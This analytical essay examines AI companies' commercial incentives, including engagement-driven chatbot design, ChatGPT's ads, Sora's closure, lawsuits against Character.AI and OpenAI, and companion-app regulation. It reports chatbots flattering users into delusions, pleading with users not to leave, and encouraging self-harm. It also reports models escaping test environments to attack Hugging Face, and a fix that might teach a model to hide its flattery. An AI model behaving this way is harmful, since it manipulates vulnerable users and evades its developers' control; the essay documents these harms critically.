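Perhaps companies make warm, talkative chatbots because people like them. Some of GPT-4o's users begged OpenAI to keep it, and most ChatGPT users could easily switch to something else.

Sora's decline also suggests that companies can't hook people at will. The app reached the top of Apple's App Store after its launch, but Sacra reports that it had fallen out of the top 100 by January 2026. Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February. xAI's companions were a disappointment too.

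This is a good reply to anyone who thinks users are helpless, but it is consistent with the profit explanation, because businesses normally make money by selling people things they want. It does challenge the claim that engagement-maximizing design harms users, and the evidence on that is mixed. But extra use doesn't always show what people want, since most people who kept talking to an AI companion after saying goodbye were still trying to leave.

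Users' wishes matter for the race explanation when customers mostly want a more capable model, because pursuing profit and pursuing capability then lead a company to do the same things. Recent revenue figures suggest that this is often true of business customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only about 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because its models had become less competitive. By late autumn OpenAI's revenue was flat. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) cites insiders who linked this to customers not increasing their spending, after a disappointing debut for GPT-6.2.

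### What one more message earns

Companies that want profit should still behave differently depending on how they get paid. One extra message shows why. Suppose a user sends 2,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and the model replies with 500. (Tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write, and developers often charge by the token.) At the prices Sacra lists for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which are $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a business customer pays

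2,000 × $0.000002 + 500 × $0.00001 = $0.009

or 0.9 cents. Suppose also that the message costs the company 0.4 cents to serve, and that an ad-supported chatbot shows an ad with one reply in ten and earns 5 cents per ad on average. Those last figures are invented.

| How the company earns money | Revenue from the message | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly subscription | 0 | 0.4¢ | −0.4¢ |
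| Advertising | 0.5¢ | 0.4¢ | +0.1¢ |
| Business use billed by volume | 0.9¢ | 0.4¢ | +0.5¢ |

Chatter that builds attachment can be profitable even under a flat subscription fee. Subscriptions look safest for anyone worried about time spent because the company loses money on each extra message, but that loss is tiny compared with the value of keeping a subscriber. If a subscription costs $20 a month and an extra message costs the company 0.4 cents, the message pays for itself when it raises the chance that the user renews for another month by one in 5,000.

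With advertising, an extra message can bring in revenue immediately, though perhaps less than the table suggests. OpenAI's ads were earning $2 billion a year before the 2026 holidays, or about $1.70 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. At a cost of 0.5 cents a message, that would cover only about six messages per user per week. Not everyone sees ads, so revenue per user is higher among those who do, but many ad-supported messages may still lose money.

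In this example, the company gains most from billing by volume, and the customer doesn't have to be present. An AI agent that reads a company's files and rewrites its software overnight can use far more tokens than a person chatting. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explained that more tokens per task mean more revenue for Anthropic. A developer paid this way might be tempted to let its agents take needless steps or write at length. The main protection is that businesses see the bill and can compare it with the work they got. Someone who pays for a companion can also see the price, but has more trouble judging whether another hour of talking helped.

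### Ads in ChatGPT

Altman postponed several projects in the December 2025 "code red", including OpenAI's advertising plans. The next month, OpenAI announced that it would show ads to some American users. Within six weeks of launch, the pilot's annualized revenue exceeded $100 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). Reuters reported that the ads were meant to help fund the high costs of developing the technology, which is the reason a company racing for capability would have for selling them. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI limited the ads to its free and cheaper plans and promised always to offer a plan without them.

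The business then grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced in August that ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue and were available in more than 40 countries. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), the figure was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, when ad revenue is unusually high. Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. A full year at the lower rate would cover about 16 days of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026.

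Ads, then, haven't done much to fund the race yet. They could later, and a company may reasonably build a business before it needs the money. But OpenAI's work on ads had little to do with capability. It built a system for buying ads, brought in more than 50 technology partners, and added tools to measure whether people bought something. If a company cared only about the race, its sole reason for doing this work would be the money it might bring in.

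Longer conversations don't necessarily bring in more ad revenue. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now bid by the click or aim for a result such as a sale, so a short chat about accounting software may earn more than three hours about a breakup. OpenAI says ChatGPT is useful to advertisers because people explain their goals and constraints there, and its system chooses ads using the current conversation. In some countries, depending on a person's settings, it can also use context from elsewhere in ChatGPT. The breakup conversation could then help select an ad the next day. This is close to what Zuboff's theory predicts, although OpenAI keeps the information and doesn't let advertisers read private conversations.

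OpenAI says that ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers and don't influence them. If it keeps that promise, the main risk is indirect, because ads give OpenAI a new reason to keep free users coming back. Those users used to be a cost, but now some of their extra use earns money. This makes OpenAI's promise not to optimize for "non-beneficial time-on-site" more important. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

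Meta had less to change, because it already sold ads based on what people do in its apps. In October 2025 it announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to personalize the ads and posts they see. A talkative user is then valuable to Meta both for the time they spend in its apps and for what they reveal. The way Meta makes money easily explains this use of conversations, which the race model doesn't explain.

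### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic, by contrast, announced in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) that Claude would remain free of ads because it wanted Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". It also mocked ChatGPT's ads in a Super Bowl commercial. But a reader's comment on MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) quotes the company as writing that it would be transparent about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the approach.

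Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude isn't very expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no sponsored answers or ad-supported plan in the company's filing, only metered use and subscriptions. Sacra reports $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, 79% of it from metered use. Even if Claude had an audience as large as ChatGPT's and earned $2 billion a year from ads, that would be little beside the $17 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter alone. Ads could also lose it the trust of businesses that give Claude their confidential files. A company that wanted only profit might make the same promise in Anthropic's position.

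Anthropic also has reasons to increase use. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. This measures the growth of accounts, so it can rise without anyone finding it harder to stop using the app. But the company depends on that growth. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which it had to make up by selling more tokens.

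Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty that ordinary companies don't have. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This gives managers room to turn down some revenue, but the duty doesn't specify how much, so it is weak evidence about what they will do.

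Anthropic's motives are especially hard to infer from its products. Mowshowitz describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. A tool that writes software can both earn money from customers and speed up Anthropic's own research. For such a product r is large, k is small, and a racer and a profit-seeker would both put as much effort into it as they could. Anthropic's relative lack of interest in companionship therefore fits its revenue model and its research plan equally well.

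Rijo points out that Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, both own stakes in Anthropic and supply its compute. Money that other companies earn from people's attention can therefore fund frontier research at a lab that sells no ads.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

The shortage of compute was a natural test because companies had to decide what to give up. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced it would close Sora. The app shut down on April 26, and developers could use the model until September 24.

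Sacra estimates that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on generating video for Sora, at about $1.30 for every 10-second clip. That would be more than 11 million clips a day, or over two for each of the app's roughly 5 million monthly users, so the daily cost may describe an earlier peak or include other uses. Even a third of the estimate, $5 million a day, would be a lot to spend on an app that people were abandoning.

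The closure also cost OpenAI money. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed afterward, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In the extended race model, that money was part of r, the capability that Sora could help buy. It would have paid for about 67 days of Sora at the estimated cost of $15 million a day.

OpenAI and outside observers gave several reasons for the decision:

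- OpenAI told CNN that it needed to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs.
- Its spokesperson said that the research team would work on world simulation for robotics, as Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports.
- The Decoder described a plan to move compute to coding tools and business customers.
- *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the resources would go to more profitable investments.
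- Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) connected the closure to a possible sale of shares to the public, before which an unprofitable app was an obvious thing to cut.

The work on robotics fits a race for capability. Moving compute to paying businesses fits a search for profit, though coding tools again serve both aims. Most of the reported reasons concern what OpenAI could sell, so on balance they favor profit. But Sora's closure is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Sora used a great deal of compute and apparently lost money, so a company pursuing either capability or profit would have closed it.

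A better test would be a profitable engagement product that a lab dropped to free compute for research. Sora doesn't qualify because it was losing money. OpenAI kept building its advertising business, which might make money. It celebrated the results of its ad pilot two days after announcing the end of Sora, and it expanded the ads for the rest of the year. A company racing for capability might do this too if it were short of cash, but it would be wrong to say OpenAI gave up engagement for the sake of capability.

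### The end of adult mode

Compute is a much worse explanation for what happened to "adult mode", the plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. Text takes little compute, and Sacra estimates that video needs about 100 times as much. The feature would have brought in some users while taking little away from research, so even a company that cared only about the race for capability might have wanted it.

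Altman announced the plan for ChatGPT's "Adult Mode" in October 2025, and OpenAI delayed it twice. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson attributed one delay to work that mattered to more users, including "gains in intelligence, personality improvements, personalization". Only the first is clearly about capability. The others could make ChatGPT more engaging for a general audience, so OpenAI wasn't simply choosing research over engagement.

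In March 2026, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that staff, advisers and investors had objected to it. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

This is one of the more awkward cases for a simple version of the capital-accumulation account, in which investors always push for more engagement, because some investors objected to a feature that would probably have increased it. Their motive may still have been financial, if they were worried about the company's reputation before a share sale. Staff and advisers may have worried more about users, and the reports don't show whose objections decided the matter. OpenAI also gave up only a possible gain, and cancelling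 the feature before launch was easier than taking it away from paying users who had come to rely on it.

### Do Chinese developers differ?

A comparison with China might show how far private profit causes engagement-maximizing design. Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, responded manipulatively to goodbyes more often than Replika or Character.AI did. This suggests that American investors are not the main reason for such design. If they were, we might expect less of it from companies in a different political system.

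MiniMax's Talkie shows that the practice isn't limited to American companies, but it doesn't show that profit is unimportant. Talkie carries ads, competes with American apps for the same kind of user, and shares a way of making money with Character.AI. If anything, this supports the view that revenue models matter more than nationality, although one app is limited evidence about a whole country.

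Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so other companies can run and modify the models. Sacra notes that American providers offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 without keeping users' data. Publishing weights is a strange choice for a company whose main aim is to hold people's attention, because the company gives up control of the interface and much of the record of what users do, and it can't easily lock anyone in.

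Releasing open weights could be a sensible choice for a developer trying to catch up in capability, because outsiders will test and improve its models. It could also be ordinary competition, since cheap models that customers can adapt put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Even if a developer doesn't try to maximize engagement, another company can use its open models in a product that does. Chai, for example, has tested DeepSeek's models in its companion app.

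We can't isolate the effect of profit by comparing these developers, because all of them compete for customers or investors. A government laboratory with no subscribers or advertisers would be a much better comparison. Researchers could send its chatbot the same goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues sent to the companion apps. If the chatbot did as much to keep people talking, private profit would be a poor explanation for the behavior.

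## How have lawsuits and laws changed the cost of this design?

How much a company gains from keeping people talking depends partly on who pays when a user is harmed. Until 2024 users nearly always paid, but families, states and legislators have since tried to make companies pay instead. So far, their efforts have changed how companies treat children much more than how they treat adults.

### What liability is supposed to do

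Suppose a feature earns a company G a year and causes its users harm worth H. A company that never pays for harm keeps the feature whenever G is positive. If it has to pay for a share q of the harm, it keeps the feature only when

G > qH

In practice q is well below 1, because most people who are harmed never sue and some who sue can't prove their case. Say a feature earns $10 million and does $30 million of harm. If users recover a fifth of their losses, the company pays $6 million and keeps the feature. To make it pay for all the harm, courts would have to award five times the loss in the cases that succeed. Punitive damages and fines for each violation can help close this gap.

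A company also can't pay more than it has, so a $30 million judgment deters a startup with $5 million no more than a $5 million judgment would. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", and many companion apps are made by companies small enough for this to matter.

### Four kinds of claim

In a defective design claim, the plaintiff treats a chatbot as a product, like a car with bad brakes, and argues that the company should have built it more safely. This claim applies most directly to engagement-maximizing design, because the defect can be the chatbot's memory, its persona or the way it pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew about a danger and didn't tell users or their parents.

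The other two claims concern deceptive statements about safety and the collection of children's data without proper consent. States favor deception claims because they can often win them without proving that the product injured a particular person. But a company may be able to resolve such a claim by changing its advertising without changing the chatbot.

Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI argues that the law doesn't apply because the chatbot's words are the company's own, since the company trained the model, set its filters and designed it to imitate people. This seems right for most of what a chatbot writes, but it is a little less clear for user-created characters, since users supply a description and sample dialogue.

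### The suits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit against Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to her complaint, he had become withdrawn, was paying $9.99 a month for the app, and had fallen in love with a character that urged him not to be with anyone else. The evidence for his attachment came mainly from his chats and journal, which show how the product affected him but not why the company designed it that way.

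In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and wrote that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The ruling made it much easier to imagine such a case reaching a jury. But she didn't find that the app had caused Sewell's death, and other courts don't have to follow her.

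Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, before it reached a jury, as Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. Google had licensed the startup's technology and rehired its founders, but says it played no part in developing the app. The two companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Texas suit, filed in December 2024, concerned minors who had harmed themselves after using the app.

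Kentucky sued that same month. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky was the first state to bring such a case, and that 42 attorneys general had written to AI companies a month earlier about sycophancy and delusional answers. Kentucky wants civil penalties and a court order to stop Character.AI from deploying what the state calls dangerous technology, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*.

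Kentucky alleges that the company designed its characters to attract children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". It also alleges that the company tracked use by age group, including children under 13, and created new characters to match demand. Some of the state's best evidence about motive was already public. In a 2023 interview, co-founder Noam Shazeer said that large companies worry about releasing products that can say anything, and that a startup can move faster. He wanted to build the app and "launch as fast as we can".

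The Kentucky Attorney General describes a race to create and dominate the market for AI companions. This was a competition for customers, so a company can cut corners for speed, as race models predict, without trying to be the first to reach any capability.

The state blacked out much of the January complaint and filed an unredacted version in October. The new material includes chats from 2025 in which characters encouraged self-harm and starvation, and an email to the company's help center from a user whom a chatbot had told to kill themselves. These records are strong evidence that the product could be dangerous and that at least one warning reached the company, but weaker evidence that the company decided to put engagement first. Horwitz notes that it isn't clear how the chats came about.

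### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence, and that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but did not end the conversations.

In October 2025 the family added a claim about OpenAI's published rules for its models. An early version required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, while a version from May 2024 barred it from ending such a conversation. The family argues that OpenAI made the change to increase engagement. The documents are real, but OpenAI may have made the change because a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated its terms by getting around the safeguards.

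In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, but also of using children's data without proper consent.

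Engagement is secondary in the states' claims against OpenAI. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase use and build dependence. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports Arizona's allegations that ChatGPT simulated compassion to prolong conversations, and that it encouraged minors to reveal personal information while sometimes discouraging them from telling their families. But sycophancy alone doesn't prove that OpenAI had those aims. Employees' accounts of return rates and the GPT-4o release would be better evidence if documents supported them.

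The states also allege that OpenAI rushed out successive models with too little testing and broke a pledge to devote more of its compute to safety research. Prosecutors called this a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). They don't need to decide whether OpenAI was racing competitors or chasing customers, because either would make it look careless.

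The claims in the eight suits are still allegations. Private plaintiffs filed four new suits on the same day and a proposed class action over children's data the day before. Many of the earlier private cases are already combined in a California court proceeding.

### How far the social-media comparison goes

The eight states suing OpenAI are following a plan that worked against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta over harm to children, and in August 2026 the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same legal strategy won $942 million from Meta, possibly in a different case. The new coalition is much smaller, and every member except Arizona has a Republican attorney general.

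Cases against chatbots may be easier to make in some respects. Meta could argue that other people had made the posts that hurt its users, but OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers. Chat logs also record what the product told a particular person, while it is harder to reconstruct what someone saw over months of scrolling.

### What the new rules require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Neither law bans engagement-maximizing design. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals and chatbots that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

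The European Union's AI Act comes closer to banning this design. It forbids AI that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause significant harm, or that exploits weaknesses such as those due to age or disability. China's internet regulator was more specific in the draft rules on humanlike AI it published in December 2025.

| Rule | What it requires or forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Safeguards against content that encourages suicide; for known minors, limits on sexual content and a break reminder every three hours | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
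| New York's companion law | A procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts; regular notices that the companion isn't human, at least every three hours in a long conversation | Up to $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China's draft rules | No design aimed at dependence; no obstructing users who want to leave; a reminder after two hours | Warnings, orders to correct the problem, suspension of the service |

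The American reminders impose little burden, because even on Chai and Character.AI a typical user would stop well before three hours. They do reach people in very long sessions, who may need them most. China's draft is the only one of the four that explicitly addresses what a companion does when someone tries to leave.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI. Such an inquiry can obtain the internal records that most lawsuits lack, but it isn't an accusation and carries no fine for a product's design.

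### Fines beside revenue

New York's maximum fine of $15,000 a day is small for a large company. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, takes in that much in under ten seconds. A full year of fines at the maximum would total about $5.5 million, slightly more than the most Character.AI ever earned in a month.

SB 243 could cost more because a company would owe damages to each user who proved a violation. If 10,000 users each proved one, the company would owe at least $10 million. That is a third of Sacra's estimate of Character.AI's annual revenue, but only 0.02% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. The same rule can therefore threaten a companion startup but have little financial effect on a frontier developer.

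Larger sums are possible. A European fine of 7% on $50 billion in revenue would be $3.5 billion, although a regulator would first have to prove harmful manipulation. A settlement the size of Meta's would equal 36% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Nobody knows whether OpenAI will face sums that large, but the possibility gives it a reason to settle or change its product.

### What companies changed

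Character.AI made the most costly change. In October 2025, just over a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. This meant losing some use by a group the app had attracted in large numbers. But families and regulators were pressuring the company by then, so the decision isn't good evidence that it would have put children's welfare first on its own.

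The change was also incomplete. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that minors could still use a feature called Stories, which included romantic and violent scenarios, and could reach open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate. Researchers working with *60 Minutes* used a false birthdate to reach those chats after the company announced its new limits.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued, and launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The company cites both in its defense, along with its break reminders, but concedes that no system can be perfect. The reminders came out about three weeks before the Raine suit, so it can't have caused them, though reports of severe harm had already appeared.

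Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies that have not been sued have begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations. Liability should have this effect, but age limits and parental controls still leave adults with much the same product.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI, a company built on engagement, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so lawsuits may not fully explain the company's failure.

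Character.AI's finances suggest that it would have lost money even without legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying 404 Media's account of a court declaration by the chief executive, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on compute and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, so even in its best month the company would have fallen more than $4 million short before legal costs. Koebler (2026) writes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company considered its business unsustainable even without those costs, though they contributed to its failure.

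Character.AI had tried to survive by switching to cheaper open models and adding ads and in-app purchases. Its large audience spent a lot of time chatting but comparatively little money, so engagement can't be equated with profit. Companies may pursue engagement because they hope, sometimes wrongly, that it will eventually make money.

Two bids won an auction in December. Smirks and Pangs offered over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, and Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of its technology and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of the first bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $1.18 for each of the app's 21 million user accounts.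 Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. A court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. In an example of the judgment-proof problem, the buyer could then run the same app without liability for most past harm, while people with claims would compete with other creditors for the proceeds.

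States have objected to other parts of the sale. Forty attorneys general warned in October that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, states tried to stop the sale of users' chat histories, which they said included explicit conversations with children (Bell, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*, 2026). The company now says no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. The buyer will receive adults' conversations so that those users can keep talking to their characters.

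### Speech, choice and proof

Companies can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, or at least a user's right to read them. Judge Conway left that question open. Plaintiffs try to avoid the question by challenging the product's design, but design and speech are hard to separate in a language model, because designing one largely means deciding what it is likely to say. A rule against daily rewards or confusing exit buttons would be easier to defend than a rule against affectionate replies.

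Adults also have some right to choose a companion that others think is bad for them, which is a good reason to treat them differently from children. Character.AI said it would shut the app down if it couldn't find a suitable buyer, which would have hurt people who enjoyed it or depended on it. But the right to choose is a much weaker defense of a company that hid the risks, since people can't weigh dangers they don't know about.

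The hardest problem is proving cause. Suppose that 100 out of a million people would have a mental health crisis in a year without a chatbot, and that using one raises the number to 120. The chatbot has caused 20 crises, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 120 is only one in six. A civil court normally asks whether a product more likely than not caused the injury. On these statistics alone, all 120 people would lose their cases, and the company would pay nothing for the 20 crises its chatbot caused.

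Chat logs can change those odds. According to the *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky cites, Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in 2023, had told Character.AI's chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and the app never alerted her parents. Such a record is good evidence that the company missed chances to help, even if a court can't be sure what would have happened otherwise. Most harm from heavy use is less visible. Someone who slowly stops seeing friends may leave nothing in a chat log that a court could connect to the product.

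## What do these cases imply for the incentive to make AI safe?

Lawsuits and laws can make an unsafe product more expensive, but a company also has to consider what it would lose by making the product safer. Race models describe one kind of loss, and the cases of ChatGPT and the companion apps show another.

### Lost speed and lost use

A lab that stops to test a model or add safeguards reaches the next capability later. In race models such as Gan's, this delay is the disadvantage of safety work. But a safeguard can also make people use a product less, even if it takes no time to add. In October 2025, Nick Turley told OpenAI's staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users.

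A rough formula for the total price is

(months of delay × value of a month) + (users lost × value of a user)

Suppose a lab values a month's lead over its rivals at $500 million and each user at $20. Extra monitoring that delays a model by two weeks costs the lab about $250 million, even if no user notices. A less flattering tone that causes no delay but drives away 5 million users costs $100 million. If every lab agreed to wait two weeks, none would lose its lead, so the monitoring would cost much less, but the less flattering tone would still cost $100 million.

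OpenAI has faced both pressure to release models on time and a security failure. Two employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. Months after the warning, in 2026, the models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organizations.

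Better monitoring of those tests wouldn't have made ChatGPT less pleasant to use, so the executives were protecting the release schedule, not user retention. We can't tell from this whether they wanted to win a race or make money, because a late release can lose a company both sales and its lead.

### Why numbers beat judgments

Even managers who care about safety can make these decisions. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding people for the part of their job an employer can measure may lead them to neglect the rest. For example, a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores has a reason to spend less time teaching creative thinking.

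Say someone divides their effort between a task the employer can measure, a, and one it can't, b. They earn β for each unit of a, and the effort costs them C, which depends only on the total. Their payoff is

βa − C(a + b)

An employee who moves one unit of effort from task b to task a earns β more for the same total effort, so they abandon b completely, however small β is. If b is essential, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary with no bonus.

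Most people care about more than their bonus, which weakens the result but doesn't remove it. Suppose a product manager has ten days before a launch. After b days of looking for bad behavior in the model, they think another day is worth 10 − b. If a day spent on retention earns them 2, they look for eight days. If it earns them 6, they look for only four, though they care about safety just as much.

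When OpenAI decided whether to release HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, managers had A/B test results showing that users liked it, but only testers' impressions that something was wrong. The company also had tests for problems such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. A manager who held back a popular model because of testers' impressions would have had little measurable benefit to point to.

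A release date is also a number. Everyone can see that a model is late, but nobody can see the attack that better monitoring would have prevented. The same argument therefore helps to explain why OpenAI's executives dismissed the warnings about testing. (It isn't clear whether any of these managers earned bonuses for use or for meeting deadlines, but praise and promotion can have the same effect.)

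Holmström and Milgrom's work suggests that an employer can measure the neglected task better, weaken the reward for the measured one, or give the two tasks to different people. OpenAI mostly tried better measurement. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it used feedback. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but people who adopt a false belief can stay satisfied with the chatbot that encouraged it.

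Some former OpenAI researchers doubted that better measurement would be enough. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for nearly four years, mostly on safety, warned in Fortune (2025) that a fix may teach a model to hide its flattery instead of dropping it. A test that catches only obvious flattery can't rule this out.

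### Which failures the market corrects

Companies quickly fix flaws that irritate their customers. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and later removed the teasing endings from GPT-5.3's answers. Other failures give a company much less reason to act:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| Irritating and obvious | HH's constant praise | Complaints and jokes almost at once |
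| Pleasant and slow | A delusion that grows over weeks | Long conversations and good ratings |
| Severe but rare | A crisis in a few users out of every 10,000 | Almost no change in the averages |
| Catastrophic | A powerful model that escapes its developer's control | Possibly nothing until it happens |

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about mathematics. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that he came to believe he had discovered a kind of math that could take down the internet. OpenAI had already withdrawn HH after the public complained about its annoying praise, but the rollback didn't prevent the praise that convinced Brooks. Judged only by how much he used the product, he would have looked like an excellent customer.

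Rare harm can go unnoticed in the same way. Imagine that a change to an app with a million users leads 5,000 more of them to stay each month, while 100 others have a mental health crisis and quit. The company's figures show a gain of 4,900 users. Unless someone investigates why the 100 left, the change looks like a success.

The attack on Hugging Face was dangerous but visible, and it fell well short of a catastrophe. OpenAI responded to this and similar incidents by pausing the training of its most advanced models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. So a public warning can change a company's behavior even when the problem is a dangerous capability. But OpenAI had received private warnings months earlier, and it can't assume that every dangerous model will cause a small disaster before a large one.

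### From flattery to catastrophe

In an essay published in the New York Times and, as *Moral hazard*, in DT Next, Adler argues that companies must show they can manage today's risks if they want people to trust them with far more powerful technology. In 2021 he led OpenAI's product safety team, which discovered that a customer's role-playing game was producing sexual fantasies, some of them involving children.

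OpenAI's view of how AI will develop somewhat supports this argument. The company used to expect a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as just one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If that's right, a company will probably approach its most dangerous release with habits it formed on earlier ones.

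A company has more to lose from a catastrophe than from making a user lonelier. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026. If its AI did $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose the whole $1.4 trillion. That is a strong incentive to be careful, but still too weak, because they would bear at most 14% of the loss. A 1% chance of such an event has an expected cost of $100 billion to the world, but at most $14 billion to the shareholders. Executives who think a catastrophe would kill them also have a non-financial reason to be careful.

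Dangerous capabilities also go through separate tests. When OpenAI explained its release process in 2025, it said it checked potential frontier models for the ability to cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons, before running an A/B test. A flattering chatbot could pass a weak personality review and still fail these checks.

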